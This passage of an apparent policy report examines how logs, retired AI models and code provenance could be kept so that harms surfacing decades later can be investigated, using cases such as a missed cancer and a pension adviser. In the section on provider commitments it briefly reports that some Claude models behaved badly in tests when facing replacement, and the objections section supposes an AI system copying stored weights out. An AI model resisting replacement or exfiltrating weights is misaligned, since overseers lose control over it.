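| AI Act, Article 12 | Provider builds in automatic logging | Lifetime of the system | 2 December 2027 for listed uses; 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products |
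| AI Act, Article 18 | Provider keeps technical and quality documentation | 10 years from the market date | Same dates |
| AI Act, Article 19 | Provider keeps logs under its control | 6 months | Same dates |
| AI Act, Article 26(6) | Deployer keeps logs under its control | 6 months | Same dates |
| Medical Device Regulation | Manufacturer keeps technical documentation | 10 years after the last device; 15 for implants | Already applies |
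| Patient-record rules | Hospital keeps images and reports | Generally 8 years in England, 10 in Germany, 20 in France | Already apply |
| American mammography rules | Clinic keeps mammograms and reports | 5 years, or 10 if the woman has no later mammogram there | Already apply |
| FCA rules on pension transfers | Firm keeps suitability records | Indefinitely | Already apply |

If the log duty had applied to the patient's scan, the hospital could have deleted the logs in September 2027, more than five years before she found the lump. The six-month minimum for keeping logs is a fiftieth of the 25 years that EU law allows for claims over latent injuries. In 2033 an investigator might still be able to read how the provider tested its system before launch, but nobody would have been required to keep the score it gave this woman. Article 18 requires member states to decide how technical documentation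 stays available if a provider goes bankrupt, but the articles on logs have no such rule.

### Choosing a retention period

An organisation can work out its own period by adding four items:

**Keep until = date of last supply + longest longstop + time for service + time for suspension**

The date of last supply is the last day on which the provider sold that version or, for a hosted model, let anyone use it. Counting from that date covers units sold late and avoids guessing how courts will date a service that changes every month. Suppose the provider withdrew the 2027 screening model on 30 June 2028. A 25-year longstop ends on 30 June 2053. A claimant who files on the last day may need months to serve the papers on the defendant, so the organisation adds a year. It adds two more in case national law pauses the time limit, for instance during negotiations, so it keeps the records until 30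 June 2056. Children's records may need to be kept longer, since the pause can last until the child turns 18. Once someone complains or sues, the organisation stops deleting any record that may be relevant, whatever the schedule.

The longstop in this sum should be the longest that applies to any claim in which the record might be needed, whoever the defendant is. A hospital that considered only its own liability would have deleted the patient's record in March 2032, when she could still have used it in a claim against the provider.

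This calculation doesn't work where the law sets no longstop, as with personal injury in England. The organisation then has to estimate how long the harm could stay hidden. For a missed cancer, 25 years is probably more than enough. For pension advice to a 45-year-old man, it makes sense to keep the record until he has been drawing his pension for several years.

Storage costs hardly matter for these records. If a national screening programme makes one million decisions a year and each record takes 50 kilobytes, the archive grows by 50 gigabytes a year and reaches 1.25 terabytes after 25 years, which fits on an ordinary hard drive. Three copies in different places would take 3.75 terabytes.

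That figure assumes that each record holds a pointer to the mammogram, while the images stay in the hospital's archive. If the images for one scan take 100 megabytes, a year's worth takes 100 terabytes, or 2,000 times as much as the records. Records of AI agents can also be far larger, because an agent may take hundreds of steps before producing a result. Chappidi and colleagues mention mobile apps that generate gigabytes of audit data within minutes. For such systems, it is worth deciding early which steps an investigator would need.

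### Showing that nobody has altered a record

Both sides in a 2040 trial need to be able to trust a record from 2027, but the hospital and the provider each have a motive to alter it in their own favor. One professional whom Chappidi and colleagues surveyed described coworkers changing data in bulk to meet their performance targets, then changing it back after the audit.

Tamper-evident storage makes such changes visible. It relies on a hash function, a calculation that turns any file into a short fingerprint, typically 32 bytes long. Changing a single digit in the file produces a completely different fingerprint, and with a sound hash function nobody can construct a second file with the same fingerprint.

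In a hash chain, each new record includes the fingerprint of the one before it. If someone alters record 500, its fingerprint no longer matches the copy in record 501. They could hide the change by recalculating the fingerprints in every later record, which is easy for a hospital that controls its whole archive. The hospital should therefore regularly send the latest fingerprint to an outsider, such as a regulator.

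Checking one old record in a chain can mean checking thousands of others, but a Merkle tree is quicker. The computer hashes the records' fingerprints in pairs, then hashes the results in pairs, until only one fingerprint, the root, is left. This takes 20 rounds for a million records. To prove that the patient's record belongs to the set, the hospital produces the record and 20 other fingerprints, one from each round. These fingerprints take up 640 bytes and reveal nothing about other patients.

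The hospital then establishes the date with a trusted timestamp. It sends the root to an independent service, which adds the time and digitally signs both. EU courts presume that the time is accurate if the service has official "qualified" status.

These methods show only that a record has not changed since it was timestamped. If the software logged the wrong version number in 2027, the archive will preserve the mistake. These methods also can't detect when a record was never made, so someone should regularly compare the number of records with the number of scans.

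Cryptographic proof of a record's authenticity can also become unreliable over time, and a court in 2050 may have to rely on a signature made in 2027. In 2017 researchers produced two different files with the same fingerprint under SHA-1, a hash function that had been widely used for years. Today's most common signatures depend on mathematical problems that a large quantum computer could solve, and in 2024 the American standards agency NIST proposed to disallow them after 2035.

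The archive should therefore hash the records and their original timestamps with a stronger function before the old method fails, and get a new timestamp for the resulting hash. A court can then follow the sequence of timestamps back to 2027. If the archive waits until someone has broken the old method, the renewal proves little, because a forger could have replaced the originals by then.

The hospital also has to keep the files readable. The provider's software may be the only program that can open the result files, and a provider that dissolved in 2031 won't update that software. The hospital can convert a copy to a publicly documented format while the software still runs, but it should also keep the original, because the converted file has a different fingerprint. If the hospital encrypts the archive, it has to keep the keys for as long as it keeps the archive.

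### The duty to delete

A 25-year archive of health data appears to conflict with data protection law. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) lets organisations keep identifiable data only for as long as their purpose requires, a principle known as storage limitation. It also gives people a right to have their data erased, with exceptions that include data needed to meet a legal obligation or to establish, pursue or defend a legal claim. But almost any file might matter in a lawsuit, so an organisation that relies on the legal-claims exception should be able to explain why it needs each field and how it chose the retention period. Legislators could remove most of the doubt by requiring long retention by law.

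Erasure requests are awkward to handle when harm may surface years later. A patient who asks a hospital in 2028 to delete her AI data doesn't know that she will need it in 2033. The hospital should at least tell her what she would be giving up.

Pseudonymisation reduces the risk of keeping the data. The archive stores each decision under a code, and a separate office keeps the list that connects codes to patients. The records are still personal data for anyone who can reconnect them, but a thief who copies only the archive gets scores without names. The hospital can also set levels of access, so that engineers who monitor error rates see totals, investigators see coded records, and the list is opened only at a patient's request or under a court order. The hospital has to keep the list as long as the records, because without it nobody can find a particular patient's scan.

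The amended AI Act already requires similar safeguards in one narrow setting. Article 4a lets companies process sensitive data to check AI systems for bias, provided they pseudonymise it, restrict and document access, and don't pass it on. They must delete it once they have corrected the bias or reached the end of the retention period, whichever comes first. A provider therefore can't rely on its bias-testing data as an archive for later claims.

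Deletion can also weaken oversight. Chappidi and colleagues give the example of a police face-recognition system that deleted images of people it did not recognise. This protected their privacy but made it harder to assess whether the system treated people fairly.

A hospital can carry out lawful deletions without breaking a hash chain if the chain holds only the records' fingerprints and the personal data is stored elsewhere. The system should add a secret random number to each record before hashing it, so that nobody can use the fingerprint to confirm a guess about the record's contents. When the hospital erases a record and its random number, the fingerprint stays in the chain and the rest of the chain can still be verified.

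### The preservation order against OpenAI

In an American copyright case, a court handled this conflict without a long-term retention rule. The New York Times sued OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, in late 2023 (O'Brien and Noveck, *News outlets urge a judge to sanction OpenAI*, 2026). The Times and other newspapers wanted ChatGPT's output logs as evidence of how it used their articles, but OpenAI was deleting some of the logs, partly because users had asked it to.

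In January 2025 Magistrate Judge Ona Wang refused to order OpenAI to preserve all its output logs, and asked whether it could separate or anonymise the data of users who wanted it deleted. By May, OpenAI had not told her whether it would do so without a court order. On 13 May, Wang (2025), in *In re OpenAI, Inc., Copyright Infringement Litigation*, ordered it to preserve and segregate all output logs that it would otherwise delete, even where a user's request or a privacy law required deletion. In June a district judge declined to reconsider the order, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025).

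The two sides then negotiated an end to it. The US District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI's Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025) lifted the general duty to preserve logs as of 26 September, after four and a half months. OpenAI had to keep the logs it had already set aside, except those from the UK, Switzerland and the European Economic Area (the EU plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway). It also agreed to keep preserving logs from accounts linked to websites the newspapers had named.

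Wang ordered OpenAI to produce 20 million anonymised logs and found the privacy safeguards adequate, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Ordered to Hand Over 20M ChatGPT Logs*. In March 2026 she ordered it to produce 88 million logs from before it installed a filter against reproducing protected texts, Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026) reports. In July the newspapers asked for sanctions, alleging that OpenAI had deleted logs and concealed for two years that it could search them for the newspapers' content, according to Law360's *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight*. OpenAI rejects the accusations and says it is protecting its users, according to 24matins' *La guerre du copyright entre la presse américain et OpenAI* (2026). In early November the case was still awaiting summary judgment, a ruling without a trial, according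 to Rijo's *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (2026).

In *New York Federal Court's OpenAI Discovery Orders Provide Key Insights For Companies*, the lawyers Maatman, Donoho and Ryan advise companies to build systems that can pause deletion for a particular user, region or product. This is sensible advice for a company that is already being sued, but it does little for victims whose harm surfaces late. Even the newspapers, which had lawyers and a lawsuit under way, waited more than 16 months for an order that covered only future deletions. A woman who doesn't know she has a tumour can't ask a court to preserve the records she will need. The exemption for European logs is also troubling, because if those logs had held evidence of injuries, people with some of the strongest privacy rights would have been the first to lose that evidence.

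### How record-keeping changes the work

Keeping records also affects the people whose work they describe. Chappidi and colleagues surveyed 100 professionals in 21 countries who build, manage or use algorithmic systems. Their organisations kept records automatically in 87% of cases and kept some by hand in 47%. Sixteen per cent had found faults in their records, such as missing or irrelevant details. In 47% of cases the organisation also used the records to monitor or improve staff performance. Twenty-three respondents reported that employees had tried to resist or evade the record-keeping, and one wrote of an "Orwellian feeling".

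The researchers call the underlying process "accountability capture". Computers can track only the parts of a job that someone has defined as recordable steps, so organisations rearrange the job to fit, and employees adapt to what the computer counts. In their example, employers began counting office badge swipes and some workers swiped in and soon left, so Amazon started counting only visits of at least two hours.

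Fifty-eight respondents agreed that record-keeping had changed their organisation, and 50 of them thought the changes were positive. The sample was small, came from an online recruitment platform and consisted mostly of people with five years' experience or less, so it is weak evidence of how radiologists would react. Only 18% saw the reuse of records for other purposes as a concern, which seems low given that nearly half of the organisations were using them to monitor or improve staff performance.

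If hospital managers rank radiologists by how often they overrule the AI, the safest course for a radiologist is to agree with it. The record of what the radiologist saw and did would then reflect self-protection, and a court in 2040 might mistake it for medical judgement. The hospital can reduce this risk by barring managers from using the archive for appraisals and by leaving out details no investigator would need, such as mouse movements.

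### Testing the archive with trace drills

An organisation can test its records without waiting for a lawsuit by running a trace drill, in which someone picks old decisions at random and tries to reconstruct them from the archive alone. The drill succeeds if that person can find the input, identify the exact version and settings, read the output, establish what the human did and confirm that nobody has altered the record. Someone who didn't build the archive should run the drill, because an engineer who did may remember details missing from it.

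A fairly small sample is enough. If 5% of the records were unusable, the chance of reconstructing 59 decisions in a row would be 0.95 to the power of 59, or about 4.8%. A hospital that reconstructs all 59 can therefore say with 95% confidence that its failure rate is below 5%. One failure raises that limit to about 8%. To show a rate below 1%, the hospital would need 299 successes in a row. The stricter test may be worth the effort for a national programme, because 5% of the 2,500 cancers missed each year in the screening example would leave 125 women without a usable record.

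Staff should draw the sample from a separate source, such as the appointment system, because a sample drawn from the archive itself would never include a scan with no record. They should also sample each generation of software separately, because a sample from all years could consist mostly of recent, intact records and miss a gap in 2027.

Most of the failures to look for are mundane:

- The record gives the model's name as "latest", which meant a different version every month.
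- The pointer leads to a folder that the hospital has since moved or emptied.
- The system stored only the current prompt or reference document, so the wording from 2027 is gone.
- The output survives, but nothing shows whether the radiologist saw it.
- The hospital's clock and the provider's clock disagree, and two versions fit the recorded time.
- The provider held the logs and deleted them when the contract ended.
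- Nobody can find the encryption key, or the list that connects codes to patients.

A drill is most useful just before an organisation switches off an old archive. If the hospital's staff had tried to reconstruct 59 old scans from the new archive in 2029, while the old one was still running, they would have noticed the missing fields on the first attempt and could have copied them across.

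## Keeping retired models so that old decisions can be tested

Suppose the hospital had passed that drill, and in 2033 the patient's lawyer could open a complete record of her scan. The system gave the scan a score of 58 and displayed warnings only for scores of 60 or higher. The lawyer can't tell from the record whether such a low score for a visible tumour was rare or normal for the system. To find out, an expert has to run the model again, which is possible only if somebody kept it. Model retention means storing a retired model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) and the software needed to run it.

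### What a working copy adds to a record

With a working copy of the 2027 model, an expert could run the patient's images again and see whether the error repeats. She could also run the model on several thousand old scans in which doctors later confirmed a cancer, and count how often it scores a visible tumour below 60. Then she could alter the patient's images and rerun them. If the score rises to 85 once she corrects the contrast, the fault may lie in how the clinic set up its X-ray machine. If the score stays near 58 whatever she changes, and the model misses a third of similar tumours, the provider bears more of the responsibility.

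Even with a perfect copy of the model, nobody can rerun the moment in March 2027 when the radiologist looked at the screen, so the expert can't tell whether a warning would have changed his mind. She also couldn't reproduce the 2,500 missed cancers in the screening example by running the model alone, because that figure describes radiologists working with the AI.

Keeping the old model would help the pensioner at least as much. The transcript of his conversation shows that the AI adviser left out most of the guarantee's value. Only a working copy would show whether the adviser did this to nearly everyone who asked or whether he was unlucky. The homeowner needs the old model much less, because engineers can test the faulty sensor library directly. Running the 2027 coding assistant again would mainly show whether it tends to make the same mistake in other people's code.

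### How soon models disappear

Companies soon retire the AI models they rent out over the internet. *Verification-Time Dependency on a Disappearing Evaluator* (Ku and Siddiqui, 2026) examines 22 retirements at three providers and finds a median of 16.45 months between release and retirement. The shortest interval was 3.9 months and the longest 40.3, and 17 of the 22 models lasted less than two years. The dates come from *The Retiring Witness*, an earlier study by Siddiqui, who doesn't claim that it covers every retirement. Later cases look similar. For example, Anthropic retired a September 2025 version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 30 November 2026, after 14 months (*Model deprecations*). The Product Liability Directive's 25-year limit for latent injuries is about 18 times the median time to retirement.

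Software that a hospital installs on its own computers may well last longer, because changing a medical device often requires a new assessment. The pension company doesn't have this protection if its adviser runs on a rented model.

A model's retirement date can also depend on which service the customer used. OpenAI (2026) removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026 but left it available to software developers. According to Anthropic, Amazon and Google set their own retirement dates for some of the Claude models they offer on their clouds. An investigator who finds that a model is no longer available on one service should therefore check the others. Older entries can also disappear from published lists of retired models. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) notes that Google's page for its Gemini service no longer includes models Google retired before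 November 2025.

### Why the replacement is a poor witness

Ku and Siddiqui's data suggest that testing a replacement in place of a retired model can be badly misleading. Siddiqui had given four language models the same 50 cases to approve or refuse, running each case three times and taking a model's most common answer as its decision. The models ran on Groq, a company that hosts other developers' models and recommends replacements for those it withdraws. Ku later paired each older model with Groq's recommended replacement and counted how often the decision changed.

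| Older model | Recommended replacement | Decisions reversed | Approvals, old and new |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | GPT-OSS 120B | 19 of 50 (38%) | 23 and 6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | GPT-OSS 20B | 32 of 50 (64%) | 49 and 17 |

Ku and Siddiqui give more weight to the 38% because the smaller Llama model approved 98% of the cases. It barely distinguished between them, so nearly any disagreement had to be a refusal by its replacement. They also point out that they chose these pairs after the experiment, and that the settings differed. The Llama models could use at most 120 tokens (pieces of words) per answer, while the GPT-OSS models could use 900 and had a reasoning setting switched on. These differences may have caused some of the reversals. The sample of 50 cases is also small, and the 95% confidence interval for the 38% runs from about 26% to 52%.

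Siddiqui's original comparisons had reversal rates of 52% and 30%, but each was between a smaller and a larger model from the same family. In the first version of the study, Siddiqui wrongly presented these pairs as predecessors and successors, but later corrected the error.

None of the cases was a mammogram, so nobody should apply these percentages to medical imaging. But even a reversal rate of 26% would be far too high for a court to substitute the new model for the old one. Anyone who offers a replacement's output as evidence should first show that the two models agreed on many saved cases.

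Deployers seldom seem to compare an old model with its replacement while they still can. In *When the Model Retires*, Kim (2026) matched 5,139 code changes on the code-sharing site GitHub to official retirements by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Kim estimates that 82% of moves away from a retired model came after the shutdown date, when it was too late to run the two models side by side. Only 4.5% of the messages describing the changes mentioned a test suite or evaluation. Much of the code on GitHub belongs to hobbyists, and a hospital should do better. Longer notice seems to help. When OpenAI gave a year's warning for one of its services, about 13% of developers moved late, compared with 86% to 98% for three Claude models with 60 to 76 days' notice. However, moving off the OpenAI service meant rewriting code, which may have encouraged people to plan.

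Kim also found applications that kept producing answers after their model was no longer available. One was supposed to identify dog breeds, but its code hid the error message and returned "Golden Retriever" every time. A decision record from that application might attribute the answer to a model that never processed the picture. A similar problem could arise when a provider redirects requests. Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes* (2026) reports that on 1 December Google announced automatic routing for some models due for retirement, so that existing software may continue to work. Customers' logs therefore need to record both the model requested and the model that answered.

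### Levels of retention and what they cost

A provider can keep anything from a folder of documents to a model that answers on demand. The costs below are for a very large language model with a trillion parameters (individual weights). At two bytes per parameter, one copy takes up 2 terabytes, and three copies in different places take up 6. At an assumed $20 per terabyte per month, storing all three copies costs $1,440 a year, or $36,000 over 25 years.

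Keeping the same model in service costs far more, because all 2 terabytes have to sit in the memory of specialised chips. If this takes 16 chips that rent for $3 an hour each, running them for a year costs about $420,000, nearly 300 times as much as storing the three copies. Running ten such models would cost ten times as much. Anthropic says it withdraws old models because the cost of public access grows roughly in line with the number of models it serves.

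| What the custodian keeps | Assumed yearly cost | What an investigator can do |
|---|---|---|
| Documentation only | Close to nothing | Read how the provider tested the model, but test nothing new |
| A frozen set of test answers | Some days of work before retirement, then close to nothing | Look up how the model handled the saved inputs |
| Weights in cold storage (offline or slow to reach) | $1,440 or less | Run the model only after rebuilding the missing software |
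| Weights with tokenizer, serving code, filters and hardware description | $1,440 plus engineers' time | Run any input, after some days or weeks of preparation |
| A model that answers on request | About $420,000 | Run any input immediately |

The law currently requires only the cheapest form of record-keeping. The AI Act requires documents and logs to be kept, but not the model itself.

A frozen set of test answers is well worth making, and a deployer can make one without the provider's help. Before the screening model is retired, the hospital could run it on 1,000 old scans whose outcomes are known, then on copies with different contrast or cropping. It would store every input, setting and output with the same fingerprints and timestamps it uses for decision records. Ku and Siddiqui propose a "preservation package" along these lines. Their package also includes the model's exact identity,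 the instructions it received, whether anyone can still run it, and a list of questions that nobody tested. The list matters because saved answers can't settle a question that someone first thinks of in 2033. If the hospital never tried images from an older X-ray machine, the frozen set won't show how the model handled them.

Weights alone may be hard to use. A language model produces nonsense without the right tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens and gives each one a number. An image model similarly depends on the code that crops and brightens each scan. Filters matter because they may have blocked or rewritten an answer before the customer saw it. The hardware description matters because software written for the chips of 2027 may not run on those of 2050.

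The custodian should therefore restart each stored model every few years, and repair or convert whatever no longer works. If the restored model's answers to the same 1,000 scans match the frozen ones, the expert has good reason to trust it on the patient's scan.

For most consequential systems, it seems sensible to require a complete package that can be restarted within, say, 30 days. Another month would add little to the delay for a victim who has already waited six years. Renting the 16 chips for a day would cost about $1,150, so a court could get nearly all the benefit of a permanently available model for a small fraction of the price.

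Many specialised models are also much smaller. If the screening model has 100 million parameters at four bytes each, one copy takes up 400 megabytes. A provider that released a new version every month for 25 years would have 300 versions, totalling 120 gigabytes. They would all fit on a memory stick, so the provider has no good reason to keep only some of them.

These sums assume that a model stays the same between releases. Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) explains that developers normally freeze a model's weights before deployment, so it learns nothing from conversations with users. If providers start selling models that learn in use, two customers could have different models at the same time. One file per release would no longer be enough, and the custodian would have to save a copy at regular intervals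 or record every change.

### Why the same model can give a different answer

An expert who restarts the right model may still get a different answer from the one in the record. A language model builds its answer one token at a time, scoring every possible next token at each step. A setting called temperature controls how much chance affects the choice. At temperature zero the software always takes the token with the highest score, so the same question should produce the same answer every time, but in practice it sometimes doesn't.

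The cause is usually rounding. Computers keep only a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add numbers can affect the total. For example, if a machine that keeps three digits adds 0.4 to 100, it rounds 100.4 to 100, and adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. But if it adds the two 0.4s first to get 0.8, then adds 100, it rounds 100.8 to 101.

A model adds up millions of numbers for each token, and the order can change from one run to the next. Servers process requests from several customers in batches, and the size of the batch can change how the chips divide up the sums. A different type of chip may also divide them differently. The resulting differences are tiny and usually have no effect. But when two tokens have almost equal scores, a small difference can change which one ranks first, and the rest of the output may then change too.

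In Siddiqui's experiment, three runs at temperature zero gave conflicting decisions in 2 of 100 combinations of model and case for each of the two model families. The explanations were less stable, with exact wording that varied in 40 of 100 combinations for the Llama models and 24 of 100 for GPT-OSS, usually without a change in the decision. Different words can mean the same thing, so these figures may overstate the instability. Still, a model's 2027 explanation is weak evidence of why it reached its decision, and Ku and Siddiqui recommend testing how stable the explanations are before relying on one.

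The screening model is simpler, since it produces a single score. Rounding might change that score from 58.00001 to 58.00002, which changes the decision only if the threshold lies between those values.

Some customers can no longer choose a temperature. Anthropic removed the setting from the version of its programming interface dated 21 October 2026. Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes* (2026) state that two Gemini models released in July ignore any value the customer sets. Answers from such models may vary by design, so a single rerun proves very little.

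### How many reruns an expert needs

The expert should instead run the same question many times and count. For an estimate with 95% confidence, the standard formula is

**n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / E²**

where n is the number of runs, p is the true error rate and E is the margin of error. Nobody knows p in advance, so it is safest to assume 0.5, which requires the most runs. For a margin of 10 percentage points, this gives 3.84 × 0.25 / 0.01, or about 96 runs. Halving the margin to 5 points takes about 384.

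Suppose an expert puts the pensioner's original question to the preserved adviser 96 times, and it leaves out the guarantee in 72 of them. The error rate is about 75%, give or take 9 points, so the omission he received was typical. When she adds a sentence spelling out the guarantee, the adviser leaves the guarantee out of only 12 answers in 96. The wording evidently mattered, although a pension company should expect customers not to know which details to mention. Ku and Siddiqui advise running the original and altered questions in pairs under the same conditions, and deciding how to analyse the results before seeing any. Otherwise an expert could try twenty small changes and report only the one that suits her client.

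If none of the 96 runs reproduces the error, the true rate could still be almost 4%, or up to 4,000 people in a company with 100,000 customers. Failing to reproduce a mistake is therefore not evidence that it never happened. An expert needs more runs to test for rare errors. Ku and Siddiqui calculate that after 30 runs without a deviation, the rate could still be about 11%, and that 157 such runs are needed to bring the upper limit below 2.4%.

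All these calculations treat the runs as independent, but ninety-six runs within one minute on one server may share batch sizes or reuse stored computations, so it is better to spread them over different days and machines. Repeating one question measures only how the model handles that question. To estimate how often the adviser misled customers in general, the expert needs questions from many different customers.

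### What the large providers promise

In November 2025 Anthropic, which makes Claude, went further than its main competitors. Its *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* promises to keep the weights of all publicly released models, and of future models in significant internal use, for at least as long as the company exists. Anthropic gives four reasons: some Claude models had behaved badly in tests when they faced replacement, users become attached to particular models, researchers want to study old ones, and, most speculatively, the models themselves might have interests that matter morally.

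The motives for the promise don't include helping injured people prove their claims, and it would need additions to do that. It covers the weights but doesn't mention the filters and serving code that shaped what users saw, and it gives outsiders no right to have a model tested.

Anthropic has done more for one model, Claude Opus 3, which it retired on 5 January 2026 but kept available to paying subscribers and to developers who ask for access. *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* explains that the company chose this model because of its unusual character and its popularity with users and researchers. Anthropic makes no such commitment for its other models. The models that hospitals and banks relied on most would be better candidates for testing old decisions.

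OpenAI gives customers at least six months' notice before it retires a generally available model, three months for specialised versions, and sometimes only two weeks for previews. Some developers may be able to pay for dedicated capacity after the shutdown. OpenAI's published policy does not commit it to keeping the weights. When the company withdrew GPT-4 from ChatGPT in 2025, its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote on social media that it would keep the weights on a "special hard drive" for future historians, as TechRadar's *Goodbye, ChatGPT-4* reports. That post gives claimants little to rely on, since it is informal and covers only one model.

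Google Cloud describes retired models as "permanently deactivated" and makes no promise about their weights in its lifecycle policy. "Deactivated" refers to customers' access, and Google may well keep the files. All three companies have commercial reasons to keep models that cost so much to train. But victims can't rely on a company to keep models it hasn't promised to keep, and the smaller firms that make medical or financial AI seldom face the same public pressure.

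Even Anthropic's promise may end too soon, because the patient's right to sue could last until 2052, when Anthropic, founded in 2021, would be 31 years old. The start-up that was her provider survived for only four years after her scan.

### Who should hold the copy

The provider is the obvious choice to keep a retired model because it already has the weights and knows how to run them. But it also has the strongest motive to discard a model that performs badly, and its copy could be lost whenever the company is sold or fails.

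If a buyer takes over an AI company by purchasing its shares, the company keeps its files and obligations, although the new owner may close the old archive to save money. If the buyer purchases only selected assets, it may take the newest model and the engineers and leave the old versions, logs and liabilities in a shell company with no staff.

In an insolvency, a liquidator or trustee has to raise money for creditors. Current weights may sell for a good price, but a five-year-old model probably won't, and storing it uses money that could go to creditors. If nobody pays the cloud company, it will eventually delete the account. In England and Wales, a liquidator may generally destroy a dissolved company's records one year after the dissolution. If the company was dissolved in 2031, its records could be destroyed in 2032, just as the patient was finding her lump. The AI Act's rule on documentation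 after a bankruptcy doesn't cover the model itself.

A deployer such as a hospital may last much longer than a start-up. If the software runs on the hospital's own computers, the hospital can keep the old installation, provided that the licence allows this and the program still works after payments stop. But the hospital may be a defendant too, and might not want to keep a model that would show its own choice of threshold caused the miss. A deployer that rents a model over the internet never has the weights. It could instead choose an open-weight model, which anyone can download. The Llama and GPT-OSS models in Siddiqui's experiment are open-weight, so people can still run them after Groq withdraws them. A pension company that expects complaints decades later has a good reason to prefer such a model, if it performs well enough.

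An escrow agent is a neutral company that holds something valuable and releases it when agreed events occur. Ryan and Sweet, who work for an escrow firm, describe the usual arrangement in *Software Escrow* (2024) as a contract between the vendor, the customer and the agent that keeps the software available if, for example, the vendor goes bankrupt. Some agents now accept AI systems, and Codekeeper's *What is AI escrow?* advertises deposits of weights, prompts and deployment settings. American bankruptcy law adds some protection. If the vendor's trustee rejects the contract, a customer who licensed the software can generally keep its rights under the licence and a related escrow agreement.

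Ordinary escrow, however, protects the customer's business, and the patient is not a party to the contract. To help her, the contract would have to let a court, or an independent expert acting for a claimant, have the model tested. The provider would have to deposit each version when it launches, since it may have no money or staff left by the time its business fails. It would also have to pay the fees in advance, possibly for 25 years, and the contract should name a successor in case the escrow agent closes. A start-up that built its product on another company's rented model can deposit only its own part, and would need that company to promise to keep the rest.

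A public archive, run by a regulator or national library, could outlast both providers and escrow agents and would have no stake in the lawsuit. But it would need engineers who can keep old AI software working, and security that few libraries now have. Providers could reasonably keep their own copies, with escrow agents holding models used in high-risk decisions and a public archive taking over any deposit whose custodian is about to shut down.

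An independent auditor should check that the archived copy is the right one, whoever holds it, because a provider could deposit an improved version or a useless file. At deposit, the auditor can run the same test inputs through the deposited model and the one in service, then publish the file's fingerprint. Secure chips can also sign a statement of which software produced a given output. But *The Half-Life of Trust* (2026) warns that manufacturers fix the signing keys into these chips, so only new hardware can replace keys that a quantum computer could break. The archive should renew the timestamps on these statements along with those on its other records.

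### Objections to keeping old models

*On model weight preservation*, by the mathematician Haggstrom, imagines that a company discovers after release that its model can help people build biological weapons. Keeping the weights could then be reckless, because a criminal might steal them or an AI system might copy them out. Haggstrom concludes that Anthropic should not have made an unconditional promise to keep weights. This is a convincing argument for an exception, but it applies to few of the models that matter here. A stolen 2027 mammogram reader, for example, would have little use beyond reading mammograms. One of Haggstrom's readers suggests keeping a dangerous model offline in a secure facility until a set date for permanent deletion. The end of the last possible claim would be a natural date. If even that is too risky, the provider could run a large set of tests under supervision and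 then destroy the weights.

Providers may also object that their weights are trade secrets, but an expert rarely needs to take a copy away. The custodian can run her inputs and return the outputs, or let her work in a locked room on a computer with no internet connection. Some questions require access to the model's internals, and *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* (Tlaie and Farrell, 2025) examines how outside evaluators could get it securely. The secrets also lose value with age, and by 2040 few competitors will want to know how a start-up built its screening software in 2027.

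Personal data is a harder problem, because models sometimes memorise parts of their training data. *Continuous validation, re-evaluation, decommissioning* gives the example of an assistant that recites someone's address, and says developers should remove the memorised information or otherwise reduce the risk. Retraining a model to forget an address also changes the model, so a custodian that keeps only the cleaned version no longer has the one that made the decision. Taking the original offline removes most of the danger, since the public can't query it. The custodian could then restrict its use to approved tests and block outputs that contain personal details. Whether this satisfies data protection law may depend on the model and the data, and legislators could help by expressly permitting such copies.

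The final objection is cost. Storage is cheap, but a small company with dozens of versions could spend much more on the engineers' time needed to keep them working. This is a good reason to limit the full duty to systems that make or shape serious decisions and accept a frozen set of answers for the rest, but a weaker reason to exempt a screening programme that reads a million scans a year. Drug manufacturers in the EU already have to keep samples of every finished batch until at least a year after its expiry date, and those samples need shelves and controlled temperatures, while the screening model would fit on a memory stick.

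## Tracing AI-written code through software and its updates

Engineers have to find the homeowner's faulty sensor library before they can test it. A heating controller may contain hundreds of pieces of code from dozens of suppliers, and any update can replace some of them. Investigators therefore need the code's provenance, a verifiable account of where it came from and what was done to it.

### How long flaws stay hidden

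The best measurements are of security vulnerabilities, flaws that an attacker could exploit. *How Long Do Vulnerabilities Live in the Code?* (Alexopoulos, Brack and colleagues, 2022) estimates how long some 5,400 vulnerabilities in 11 large open-source projects had been in the code before developers fixed them. The average was 1,501 days, or just over four years, and the median was just under three years. Flaws lasted about two years in Chromium, the basis of Google's Chrome browser, and almost eight in the programming language PHP.

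The lifetimes roughly follow an exponential distribution, so it is easy to estimate what share of flaws is still in the code after t days:

**share remaining = e^(−t / average lifetime)**

By this calculation, 8.8% of vulnerabilities across all the projects last at least ten years (3,652 days), as do 28% of those in PHP. If ordinary defects last as long as these vulnerabilities, about one in eleven will last beyond the ten-year limit after which the Product Liability Directive seems to bar claims over dormant defects. Since 18% last at least seven years, a flaw that surfaces after that long, like the one in the sensor library below, would not be unusual.

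The true figures may well be higher, because the sample includes only flaws that somebody found, and each flaw's lifetime is measured only until developers repair the source code. Products in people's homes may run the old version for years after that. *Open Source, Open Threats?* (2025) measured the time from the first faulty release to the first repaired one and found averages of 847 to 1,473 days, depending on the package ecosystem (a collection of ready-made libraries that programmers use).

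These averages can't be used to date an individual flaw. Alexopoulos and colleagues mostly estimated when a flaw arrived from the age of the lines that its repair changed, and the error for a single flaw has a standard deviation of more than 900 days. A court deciding whether a flaw was there at launch or came with an update two years later needs the code's actual history.

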